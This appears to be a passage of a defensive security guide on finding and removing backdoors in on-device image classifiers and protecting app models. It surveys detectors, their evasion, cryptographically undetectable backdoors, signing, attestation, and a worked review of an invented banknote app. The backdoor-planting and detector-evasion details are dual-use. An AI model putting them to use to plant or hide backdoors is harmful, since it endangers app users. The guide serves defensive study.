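TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested many detectors on models that the detectors' designers had not seen. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It was faster and did best on small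 models when there were reference models to compare with.

Weight analysis was much easier when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a known one, because analysts could examine just the difference between the two. This helps app teams because many app models start from a public network. A team should ask its supplier exactly which model was fine-tuned, then download that model from its original publisher.

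TrojAI mainly scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a team with a single model to release needs to know which suspicion score should count as an alarm, and AUC doesn't provide that threshold.

Newer studies show that older detectors can work poorly outside the conditions they were designed for. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested 50 models based on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. Neural Cleanse, an older detector, had an AUC of 0.495, compared with 0.973 for the study's own method. The new method classified 47 of the 50 models correctly (94%), but flagging every model would have scored 80%, because 40 of them had backdoors.

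Attackers can also make detection harder by altering fewer training pictures. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that with only 0.1% of the pictures altered, detection accuracy was 54% for the method UNICORN and 72% for BTI-DBF. The methods' original papers had reported 95% and 100%, but with 5% of the pictures altered.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) tested three established reconstruction methods on backdoors designed to evade them. The methods generally had high accuracy but often missed the infected classes. If one class in ten has a backdoor, a detector that labels every class clean is still 90% accurate.

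Trigger reconstruction has performed best overall in these tests, but no version leads in all of them. Researchers who introduce a new detector also choose the attacks and the settings for competing detectors, so their rankings need independent confirmation.

### Dealing with false alarms

Clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. *DeBackdoor* raised false alarms for the digit 8 because small changes can give other digits the features of an 8. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit natural trojans too, so they can be worth fixing.

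To investigate an alarm, a team can train a clean model of the same design on its own data and run the same search. If the same class stands out with a similar pattern, the alarm probably has a natural cause. If the pattern works only on the supplier's model, a backdoor is more likely.

The comparison model needs training settings similar to those of the model being tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studied language models, found that its detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

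Models with many classes need extra care because Neural Cleanse can flag clean classes by chance. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks small enough to be flagged, or about 23 in a model with 1,000 classes. Real mask sizes don't follow this distribution exactly, so a team should set its threshold using its own clean models.

### Mixing pictures at run time

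STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, checks incoming pictures instead of the model. It blends each one with many clean pictures, for example 100, one at a time, and runs the model on every blend. The model's answers should vary for an ordinary picture, because each blend contains a different clean picture, but should stay the same if the incoming picture contains a strong trigger.

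STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where *p* is the model's score for each class. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes give an entropy of 0.08 bits, while equal scores for four classes give 2 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects a picture if the average is too low. In tests on small pictures, the researchers set the threshold to reject 1% of clean pictures, and fewer than 1% of triggered ones got through.

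This blending test can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release, because it finds a backdoor only when someone supplies a picture containing the trigger. It is also slow on phones, because each blend needs its own prediction. MobileNetV2 took 147 milliseconds per prediction on the mid-range phone that Hua and colleagues used, so 100 blends would take almost 15 seconds. A server could check uploaded pictures this way more easily.

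STRIP needs no gradients, so it works on 8-bit files. It assumes that the trigger still works after blending, which is doubtful for a faint trigger that the attacker calculated for one picture. A large, clear DeepPayload trigger may survive, but the attacker also chooses the scores that the branch outputs. If they give the target class 0.51 and spread the rest evenly over 999 other classes, the entropy is about 5.9 bits, which is probably high enough for STRIP to accept the picture. The answer would still pass an app's confidence threshold of 0.5. A defender could catch this by also checking whether many different blends produce exactly the same scores.

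### Pruning and retraining

A team can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, runs clean pictures through the network and removes the neurons that respond least, since neurons that serve only the backdoor should stay inactive on ordinary pictures. It then retrains the network on clean pictures. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic-sign model, accuracy fell rapidly.

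Retraining on clean pictures alone has produced conflicting results. According to Li and colleagues, it stopped 94.1% of attacks on a model for handwritten digits in an early study, *Neural Trojans*. Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected backdoors planted through poisoned training data. They also tried "unlearning", adding the reconstructed trigger to some of the pictures but keeping the correct labels. For both methods, they retrained the model with one pass through a set of pictures, usually a tenth of the original training data.

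| Model and attack | Attack success before | After retraining on clean pictures | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Public figures, BadNets | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

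Longer retraining might have worked better, but a team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell when it has retrained the model enough. Unlearning is much more effective, though it lowered the accuracy of the traffic-sign model from 96.51% to 92.91%.

A repair can also look more successful than it is if a team tests only the trigger it reconstructed. Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the model with the TrojanNN square. The reconstructed trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

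Retraining doesn't require knowing the trigger, so it could weaken a sample-specific backdoor, but Wei and colleagues did not test this on BARWM. Retraining would probably leave a DeepPayload branch in place, so the team should delete the branch instead. If the model is an 8-bit file, the team should retrain a full-precision copy, convert it again and repeat the tests on the new file.

Even after all this, some of the backdoor may remain. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved.

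### Inspecting the graph

A backdoor added as an extra branch is hard to find by searching for triggers but fairly easy to see in the model's graph. Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of TrojAI because a buyer can find them by checking the model's structure. Li and colleagues also suggest scanning models for strange structures.

The reviewer first converts a clean copy of the published network with the same version of the converter, because converters often merge or rename operations. They then list the operations in both files and look for:

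- a second path from the input to the output
- an extra resize near the input, such as DeepPayload's resize to 160 by 160 pixels
- operations that compare a value with a threshold or turn it into 0 or 1
- a stored array with the same length as the output
- a final step that mixes or replaces the class scores

None of these proves an attack. Some networks multiply their internal values by calculated weights, and many object detectors use comparisons to discard overlapping boxes. The reviewer should be able to explain every operation that the clean copy lacks. This is harder for a custom network with no published design, so the team should ask the supplier for the code that builds it.

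Inspection works on 8-bit files and doesn't depend on whether the trigger is visible. It cannot find BARWM, BadNets or a backdoor activated by rounding, because all three kinds of backdoor are in the weights.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found in any realistic amount of time, and describes two main kinds.

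One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The attacker hides a signature in tiny changes to the picture, and the model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. The signature depends on the rest of the picture, so copying it to another picture doesn't work. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. The method works with any classifier if the signature scheme is secure. But someone who opens the model file might notice the operations that check the signature.

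A second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to certain simple networks in which one layer has random weights and training sets only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly altered distribution. Telling them apart from weights drawn from the intended distribution would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

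The proof for this second kind doesn't cover deep networks such as MobileNet, where every layer is trained, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in a typical phone model is undetectable. It does rule out a test that works on every possible model. The signature method also needs exact pixel values, which a camera, JPEG compression or resizing would probably change. The method is a greater threat where the attacker can control the tensor directly.

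Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues responded in 2024 with *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 when the input is 4. The defender picks a random number, such as 7, adds it to 4, and runs the model on 11 and 7 instead. The model returns 33 and 21, which differ by 12, the correct answer for 4. Repeating this with other random numbers protects against occasional wrong answers.

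The method relies on the correct answers following a simple rule. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and some that a few wave-like patterns can describe. Photograph labels don't follow such a rule, so the guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary image classifiers. If a backdoor in an app could cause serious harm, training a published network from scratch on data the team trusts is safer than using the supplier's weights.

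### Which tests to run first

A team with a trusted original should first compare the hashes and, if they differ, compare the graphs, weights and outputs. A team without one should first inspect the graph, then test the converted file with likely triggers such as stickers and coloured squares, and then attempt trigger reconstruction. The effort estimates below are rough, apply to one image classifier, and are listed from lowest to highest.

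| Test | Rough cost | Added graph branch | Fixed trigger in the weights | Sample-specific trigger | 8-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hash with a trusted original | Seconds | Finds any change made after approval | Finds any change made after approval | Finds any change made after approval | Works |
| Compare graph with a trusted or published design | An hour or so | Usually finds it | Cannot find it | Cannot find it | Works |
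| Run the same tensors through the original and the suspect | Hours | Finds it if the branch raises false alarms | Shows changed scores | Shows changed scores | Works if both files use the same conversion |
| Measure accuracy on clean pictures | Hours | Rarely finds it | Finds only clumsy attacks | Finds only clumsy attacks | Works |
| Try likely triggers | About a day | Finds it only with a similar trigger | Finds it only with a similar trigger | Very unlikely to find it | Works |
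| Reconstruct the trigger | Hours to weeks | Unlikely to find it with gradients | Often finds small triggers | Doubtful; not tested on BARWM | Needs a trainable copy or a search without gradients |
| Retrain on clean pictures | Days | Probably leaves it in place | May weaken it | Not tested on BARWM | Needs a trainable copy and a new conversion |
| Mix pictures at run time | About 100 extra predictions for every picture | May catch a triggered picture | Often catches a triggered picture | Doubtful | Works |

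## Protecting the model and the code after release

Even if a team tests its model thoroughly, users may run a different one. Protection after release should provide both integrity, which means that the phone runs the model and code the team approved, and secrecy, which means that outsiders can't read the model. Most studies of published apps have measured secrecy, although replacing a model or altering its pre-processing violates integrity.

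### How many apps leave their models readable

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found machine-learning models in 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps collected from Google Play and two Chinese stores. In 602 of these apps (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. Among the Google Play apps with models, only 26% encrypted them.

*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found 245 distinct models in 568 apps. Of the models, 177 (72%) had no protection, 60 (24%) were encrypted, and 8 ran in closed frameworks that the researchers could not load outside the app.

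The 41% and the 72% differ because the first counts apps and the second counts distinct models. A few suppliers sell encrypted models to many apps, so encryption is more common among apps than among models. Sun and colleagues also counted each model once and found that 23% of those on Google Play and 26% of those in the Chinese stores were encrypted, close to the 24% that Deng and colleagues found. Both studies suggest that about three-quarters of distinct models were unencrypted.

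Encryption often failed as well, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on their own phones and copied the decrypted models from memory. They tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and extracted models from 18 of those (62%, although the abstract gives 66%). The same models, with the same protection, appeared in 347 apps.

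*THEMIS* (2025) reports that an earlier method of copying models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial. Encryption therefore makes copying somewhat harder. But an attacker who can make the app's own code run the model may not need to extract it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) cites a tool, DeMistify, that reused models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. It also cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps, but that count doesn't show what share of today's models are unencrypted.

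### Signing the model file

Protection starts before developers add the model to the app, with a record of where the file came from. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a tool called Model Signing, which signs a list of hashes covering all of a model's files. Changing a label list or settings file therefore also invalidates the signature. The check runs on the team's computers, so it doesn't slow the app.

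A signature protects against someone replacing the model on a download site or in the team's storage, but not against a malicious model supplier, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

Converting a model for phones changes its bytes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The team should sign the converted file. It should also record the hashes of the source model and the calibration data, along with the converter's version and settings, so that someone else can repeat the conversion.

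### What the app's own signature covers

An Android developer also signs the whole app package, including any model and labels inside it. Changing a single weight invalidates this signature. Anyone else who repackages the app has to sign the altered copy with a different key, and Android will not install that copy as an update to the genuine app.

Android may install an altered copy of an app on a phone that doesn't have the genuine app, if the user allows installation from that source. App signing therefore doesn't stop people from using an altered copy, but it helps a reviewer identify one by comparing its certificate with the developer's.

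The app's signature also can't cover a model that the app downloads later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, which suggests that these apps downloaded one. Of these, 45 were on Google Play, where the study found 178 apps with a model in the package.

### Checking the hash when the model loads

The app can store the expected hash of its model, hash the model file each time it loads, and refuse to run if the hashes differ. This catches an attacker who can overwrite the stored model but can't change the app's code. Someone who repackages the app can replace the expected hash along with the model, or delete the check.

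The app must run the same bytes that it checked. If it hashes the file, closes it and lets the framework open it again, an attacker with access to the app's storage can replace the file in between. A safer app reads the file into memory once, hashes that copy and gives it to the framework. For MobileNetV2, with about 3.5 million weights of four bytes each, the copy takes up about 14 megabytes. A phone that hashes 500 megabytes a second would hash it in 28 milliseconds.

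More elaborate checks take longer. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device models, describes MMGuard, a tool that checks the model's hash and ties the model to one app. It scrambles some of the weights so that only a key derived from the app's signature can restore them. Start-up took 50–69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average. MMGuard could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically, and most failures involved models or operations it didn't support.

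A check at loading time can't detect later changes in memory. OneFlip, an attack from 2025, relies on Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Because of how computers store decimals, flipping a single bit can turn 0.75 into 1.5. The attacker uses such a flip to enlarge one weight in the last layer, then calculates a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight.

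To flip a chosen bit in the weights, the attacker must know the weights, run a program on the same device, and get that bit into a part of memory that is prone to flipping. Most app teams should deal with simpler attacks first. A team that does need protection against bit flips can rehash the weights in memory at intervals, which takes about 28 milliseconds each time in the example above.

### Delivering a model separately

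An encrypted connection to the developer's server prevents someone on the same Wi-Fi network from replacing a model during download. It doesn't help if an attacker puts a bad file on the server or overwrites the model after it arrives. Building the model's expected hash into the app is impractical because the model may change several times between app releases.

The usual solution is to build the developer's public key into the app and send a small signed file, called a manifest, with each model. The manifest should contain the model's hash, its version number, the app versions it works with and an identifier for the pre-processing it needs. The app then does the following:

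1. Check the manifest's signature with the built-in key.
2. Compare the model's hash with the one in the manifest.
3. Reject any version older than the newest one it has already accepted.
4. Confirm that the app has the right pre-processing code.
5. Repeat the signature and hash checks whenever it loads the stored model.

Without the version check, an attacker could send an old model that has a valid signature but a known weakness. The private key should be kept on a different machine from the download server, so that someone who breaks into the server cannot sign their own model. Checking a signature takes very little time compared with downloading the model.

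If a check fails, the app can return to the model in its package. It should also report the failure, because an attacker may be corrupting downloads to keep users on the older model.

### Why encryption does not prove that a model is genuine

Wei and colleagues suggest five defences against BARWM, their attack that retrains an app's model to add a backdoor: encrypting the model, releasing it only to authorised users, converting it to native code, masking its weights and encrypting its labels. These measures could stop an attacker from obtaining a model to retrain, but none of them checks which model the app loads.

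An attacker who has obtained the model can change the app so that it skips decryption and loads an unencrypted replacement. If they have also found the app's key, they don't need to change its code. Encryption normally uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file, so they can use that key to encrypt a replacement that the app will accept. This doesn't work if the model is signed, because the app contains only the public key, which can't create signatures.

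Research on defences also focuses on keeping models secret. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences addressed theft, while only about a quarter of the attacks involved it. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but no defence paper addressed them.

Keeping the model secret still helps because it makes it harder to retrain the model or calculate adversarial examples. Hiding how the app uses the model helps too. Deng and colleagues at first used standard methods and could attack only 16 of their 245 models. They succeeded against 116 after analysing the apps to work out what inputs each model expected and what its outputs meant, and training substitutes for models they couldn't load.

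Encryption hides much less when a model is nearly identical to a public one. An attacker who guesses that an encrypted model is a lightly changed MobileNet can start from MobileNet's public weights. In 2021, Huang and colleagues attacked ten app models using the public models they were derived from. The two app models closest to their public versions misclassified 45% and 57% of the altered images, while the other eight misclassified between 4% and 28%.

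One leak can also affect many apps. Sun and colleagues found 81 apps containing the same encrypted model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. If an attacker extracts the model from the weakest app, encryption in the other 80 no longer keeps it secret.

Encryption makes outside review harder, so a team that encrypts its model should give reviewers the unencrypted file and a way to confirm that the app loads the same model.

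### Obfuscation and compiled models

Obfuscation makes a model's file hard to understand while leaving the model able to run, for example by renaming layers and adding useless ones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that one tool, ModelObfuscator, slowed predictions by only about 1% but increased memory use by about 20% and added between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes to the app. An extra 59.8 megabytes would be a large increase for an app with a 14-megabyte model.

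Someone who watches the app run can still recover much of an obfuscated model. A later tool, DynaMO, tries to prevent this by transforming the weights of pairs of operations so that the two operations give correct results only together. It reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory.

Developers can also compile a model into the app's native code, which leaves no separate model file to find or replace. The app's signature then covers the model along with the other code. But attackers can reverse-engineer compiled models too, as *NeuroDeX* (2025) and other projects have shown. Developers who compile a model also have to test the compiled version, since compilation can itself activate a backdoor.

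Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out that all of these methods are limited because the protected model must still compute the original result when the app runs it. An attacker can observe that calculation, or use the app as a black box without understanding the model.

### Checks against repackaging

An app can read the certificate that signed its package and exit if the certificate isn't the developer's. This check adds almost no overhead at run time, and it would stop an attacker who uses an automatic tool without examining the app. In the DeepPayload study, 34 of 116 apps resisted repackaging.

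*THEMIS* provides a second, indirect measurement. It watermarks models in published apps so that owners can recognise stolen copies, which requires changing some of the weights. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that it succeeded in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%). It failed in the rest because the apps checked for repackaging or used decryption code that the tool didn't recognise, so repackaging checks stopped it in fewer than one app in five.

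Neither result shows how long the checks would delay a skilled repackager, who can edit the app's code to remove them or make them always succeed. Repeating the checks in several places slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

### Platform attestation

Attestation moves the decision about whether to trust an app from the app itself to the developer's server. With Google's Play Integrity, the app requests a signed statement about itself and the phone. The server uses this statement to check whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone passed Google's checks. Apple's App Attest creates a private key in the iPhone's secure hardware. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app, and the app then uses the key to sign requests to the server.

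A repackager can delete the code that obtains the statement, but the server can refuse to serve the altered copy. Each statement must be tied to one request, for example through a random number from the server, so that an attacker can't reuse a statement from a genuine phone.

Attestation has little effect on an app that works entirely offline, such as a flower identifier, because there is no server to refuse requests. For other apps, it adds a network request and requires someone to run the server. A strict policy may also lock out honest users whose phones lack Google's services or fail its checks.

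Attestation of the app doesn't cover a model that the app downloads later, but it works well with a check on the model. Attestation gives the server evidence that the app's code is unmodified, and that code checks the model's signature and hash. A team should test both checks with an altered copy of its app and with an altered model, because attestation gives no protection if the server ignores a bad verdict.

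### Keenadu and the limits of checks inside an app

All the checks that run inside an app are reliable only if the phone's system software has not been tampered with. Keenadu, Android malware reported in February 2026, tampers with that software. Sophos (2026), drawing on an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, reports that Keenadu hides in a system library that every Android app needs. It injects itself into Zygote, the process from which Android starts all apps, so each app on an infected phone has a copy of the malware in its own memory.

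By 4 March 2026, Sophos had found the Keenadu malware on more than 500 devices, mostly low-cost models, in 40 countries. Kaspersky concluded that someone had added it while the phones' firmware was being built, so a user could be infected without installing anything.

Keenadu downloads additional modules for particular apps. Sophos lists modules that target shopping apps and Chrome, and others used for advertising fraud, but reports no attack on an image model.

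Malware that can tamper with the app while it runs could change the tensor just before the model runs, overwrite the scores, or make the hash check report a match. The app package and model file would stay intact, with valid signatures. A reference-tensor test on a clean phone would also pass, because the tampering happens only on infected phones.

Attestation may not detect such malware either. A phone's start-up checks confirm that the manufacturer signed the system software, so infected firmware passes if the manufacturer unknowingly signed it. Sophos advises organisations to consider restricting affected phone models until their firmware has been updated. A bank could apply the same restriction on its server. Running the image model on the server would protect the calculation, but the malware could still alter the photograph before the app sends it.

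### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the phone that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. A model that runs entirely inside one should stay secret and unmodified even if malware controls Android. A TEE is the only protection described here that is meant to stop someone who controls the phone from reading or changing the model as it runs.

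TEEs usually have little memory and limited access to the graphics chip. This is a serious restriction, since Sun and colleagues found that 54% of apps with on-device models used the graphics chip. How much a TEE slows a model also depends heavily on the design. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that TZ-LLM, a system that runs language models in a TEE, took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first piece of text and 1.3–4.9% longer for the rest. Those figures don't apply directly to image classifiers.

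Some designs save time by keeping only part of the model in the TEE and sending disguised weights to the graphics chip. The ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights from such designs by comparing the disguised weights with those of public models. Building a private model from a public one can therefore weaken this protection too.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted trusted execution environment (TEE) system that works across model formats, frameworks and processors. This is the main obstacle for an ordinary app team that wants to run its model in a TEE. Most teams can use secure hardware to store a key, but that doesn't protect the model once the app has decrypted it into ordinary memory.

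| Protection | Main aim | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Integrity | Replacement before the app is built | A malicious supplier can sign a backdoored model |
| App signature | Integrity | Altered copies posing as updates | New installations of a copy; downloaded models |
| Hash or signature check at loading | Integrity | Someone who overwrites the stored model | A repackager can remove it |
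| Encryption | Secrecy | Copying the model straight from the package | The decrypted model is in memory |
| Obfuscation or compilation | Secrecy | Quick inspection and simple model replacement | Analysis of the running app |
| Check against repackaging | Integrity | Automatic repackaging tools | A person can remove it |
| Attestation | Integrity | Altered apps that need the server | Offline apps; infected firmware with a valid signature |
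| TEE | Both | Malware that reads or changes the model | False input; limited support |

None of these protections stops an image supplier, because an adversarial example or a crafted photograph reaches the model through genuine code.

### Protecting the pre-processing as well

A protected model gives the wrong answer if the app turns the photograph sideways first. The app's signature covers the pre-processing code, but a check on the model file doesn't. A model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) will also process whatever tensor the app supplies.

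Developers can narrow this gap by moving pre-processing into the model's graph, so that the model's hash and signature cover it. Normalisation is the easiest step to move. If *p* is a pixel value from 0 to 255 and the network expects values between −1 and 1, its first layer calculates

$$\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{p_i}{127.5}-1\right)+b=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{127.5}\,p_i+\Big(b-\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

The right-hand side takes the original pixel values, so the developer can divide the layer's weights by 127.5 and adjust its constant. The app then has no normalisation code that a developer could get wrong or an attacker could change. However, many networks add a border of zeros around the picture. Zero means mid-grey before this change and black after it, so results near the edges will differ. Adding the division and subtraction as separate operations at the start of the graph avoids this problem but makes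 the model slightly slower.

Resizing can move into the graph too. If every picture arrives at 2,016 by 2,016 pixels, averaging each 9-by-9 block shrinks it to 224 by 224 and uses every pixel. The input then has 12.2 million numbers, which take up 12 megabytes as 8-bit integers or 49 megabytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The app still has to decode the photograph, turn it upright and bring it to the fixed size. Someone who repackages the app can interfere with any of those steps or replace the whole graph.

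Stopping someone who controls the phone requires a protected path from the camera to the answer. The TEE would have to receive the picture directly from the camera, prepare it, run the model and sign the result together with a random number from the server. Without the signature, ordinary app code could change "no match" to "match". LEAP, a research system described by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, provides part of this path by running the model and its code in an isolated sandbox with exclusive access to peripherals.

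Each step moved into the TEE adds code that must be free of bugs, which is hard to ensure for image decoders because they are complicated. Even a fully protected path wouldn't stop an attacker from holding a printed face in front of the lens. A flower app can get most of the benefit by putting normalisation in a signed graph. A bank that relies on a face match should also have evidence that doesn't depend on the phone's camera, such as a separate identity check before a large payment.

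## A worked review of one app, from camera to result

This section reviews an invented Android app that tells blind people which banknote they are holding. The user photographs a note, and the phone says "twenty euros". The app's team is also invented, as are any test results below that have no named source. But the risk is realistic. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the 54 apps that Li and colleagues found vulnerable to DeepPayload included some for cash recognition.

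The team downloaded a public MobileNetV2, fine-tuned it on 16,000 photographs from volunteers and converted it to an 8-bit TFLite file. The model classifies each photograph as one of the seven euro notes or "no note". The app crops each photograph to 3,024 by 3,024 pixels and shrinks it to 224 by 224 with nearest-neighbour resizing. At this scaling ratio of 13.5, the resizer reads about one pixel in 182. Users can also open saved photographs. The app works offline but sometimes downloads a new model, for example when new notes come into use.

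A product owner, a model engineer, an app developer, a tester and a release manager share the review. In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs, but the tester should not be the person who trained the model.

### Deciding which attackers matter

The product owner starts by asking who gains from a wrong reading. Someone could gain by handing a blind customer a €5 note as change and claiming it is a €50 note. This person is an image supplier because they control what the camera sees. A model supplier could help them by planting a backdoor that a sticker triggers, and a repackager could offer an altered copy of the app in another store. The phone's owner gains nothing by cheating themselves, so the review leaves out attacks by the owner. It also records that the team can't protect a phone with infected firmware.

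Simple attacks deserve attention before sophisticated ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of calculating pixel changes. With a banknote, the equivalent is a folded corner or a thumb over the number.

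A colour photocopy of a €50 note is even simpler, and "fifty" would be the correct output for it. So the product owner decides that the app will tell users it can read a note's value but cannot detect counterfeits.

The image-scaling attack matters less here than one might expect from the resizer's 0.55%. A blind user doesn't look at the file, so an attacker could send an ordinary photograph of a €50 note instead. For the same reason, showing the user a preview of the shrunken picture wouldn't help. The attack still threatens the training photographs, because sighted team members check those by eye. It could also mislead a user who asks a sighted friend about a saved picture.

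This step passes if every attacker position has a planned defence or a written reason for leaving it out. The product owner signs the list.

### Tracing the model and its training pictures

The model engineer downloads MobileNetV2 again from its original publisher, compares its hash with that of the file the team fine-tuned, and compares the converted graph with a clean conversion of the same network. The model passes if the hashes match and the engineer can explain every extra operation, such as the new final layer with eight outputs. If nobody knows where the original file came from, the model fails and the team fine-tunes a fresh download, which takes less work than searching a suspect model for an unknown trigger.

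A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor added by the publisher, and replacing the final layer may not remove one. Vassilev and colleagues describe latent backdoors, which attackers design to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers on clean data. The engineer therefore fine-tunes all the layers. This may weaken a latent backdoor but doesn't guarantee its removal, so the trigger tests later in the review are still necessary.

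The engineer separately checks a random sample of 300 of the volunteers' photographs, which has a 95% chance of including at least one altered picture if an attacker has altered 1% of them. She shrinks each sampled photograph once with nearest-neighbour resizing and once with area averaging, then compares the results. If a black square or a different note appears in only one of them, someone has probably altered the photograph, and the team stops using that volunteer's pictures until it has checked them all. The check can miss faint triggers, and it is less likely to catch an attack that alters fewer pictures.

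The engineer also records where the model and photographs came from, their hashes, and the converter's version and settings. *ATLAS* (2020, last updated July 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them from the US non-profit MITRE, recommends keeping such a record, which it calls an "AI bill of materials". If someone later finds a backdoor in that public model, the team can tell at once whether they used the same file.

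### Checking the tensors

The app developer runs the reference-tensor test on the release build, using references from the model engineer. The test covers live and saved photographs, with the phone upright and sideways.

Suppose the camera route passes, but the flat test image fails when the developer opens it as a saved picture. Its red, green and blue values should be 0.569, −0.216 and −0.608 before the app converts them to integers. The app produces −0.608, −0.216 and 0.569, so it has swapped red and blue.

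This fault is serious for euro notes because the €10 note is mainly red and the €20 note mainly blue. Swapping the colours makes a ten look roughly the colour of a twenty to the model. The step fails until the developer corrects the colour order and every test image is within the agreed tolerance. The model engineer confirms the result.

### Replacing the resizer

The team decides to replace nearest-neighbour resizing with area averaging. Apart from any security benefit, this reduces aliasing, which can turn the fine printed lines on banknotes into coarse patterns.

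To confirm the change, the tester runs the random-grey test with a 3,024-pixel square. For this ratio, the expected values are:

| Resizing method | Standard deviation after shrinking |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 74 |
| Bilinear without anti-aliasing, as in OpenCV | 46 |
| Area averaging | 5 |

A value below 10 passes. A value near 46 would mean the developer chose a smoother-looking method that still skips most of the picture.

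The model engineer then fine-tunes the model again with the new resizer, makes new reference tensors and resets the confidence threshold. The app developer repeats the tensor test. If accuracy has fallen for any note, the team investigates before continuing, because a good average can hide a problem with one value.

The developer also limits the size of saved pictures so that a huge file can't freeze the app. MITRE recommends limits on input size, memory and running time for AI workloads in general. The tester checks the limit on the slowest phone the team supports.

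### Testing the file that users will run

The tester compares the 8-bit model from the signed release build with the full-precision version, on each type of processor the app may use.

Suppose conversion changes 8 labels in 1,000 for a clean model of the same design and 11 in 1,000 for the app's model. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the tester still looks at the 11 pictures whose labels changed. If they show blurred notes and the new labels vary, the model passes. If 9 of the 11 new labels are "fifty", the model fails until someone can explain why.

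The tester next checks the likely triggers. Banknotes in circulation already carry pen marks, ink stamps, stickers, tape and staple holes, so an attacker could use any of these as a trigger without making people suspicious. The tester photographs each of the seven notes 20 times with each of these five marks, for a total of 700 photographs, and uses the training code to prepare them all for the model.

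Each mark appears in 140 photographs, of which 120 show notes other than the attacker's chosen value. A backdoor that responded to the mark half the time would give about 60 wrong readings, all with that value. If the mark causes no wrong readings in the 140 photographs, the true rate at which it causes errors is probably below about 2% under similar conditions. The result doesn't apply to marks the tester didn't try.

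Trigger reconstruction is also quick because the model has only eight classes. At the 14.6 seconds per class that Wang and colleagues measured, the search would take about two minutes, and even a search ten times slower would take about 20 minutes. With so few classes, one unusually small mask is weak evidence of a backdoor, so the tester runs the same search on the clean comparison model.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that most defences against backdoors were designed for fixed trigger patterns. A model that passes a backdoor check may therefore still respond to sample-specific triggers, which differ from image to image, mainly in saved files.

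The tester decides whether the model passes. If it fails, the model engineer starts again from another public model, and the release manager does not publish the failed one.

### Protecting the release

The release manager signs the app and gives each downloadable model a signed manifest. The model engineer moves normalisation into the graph.

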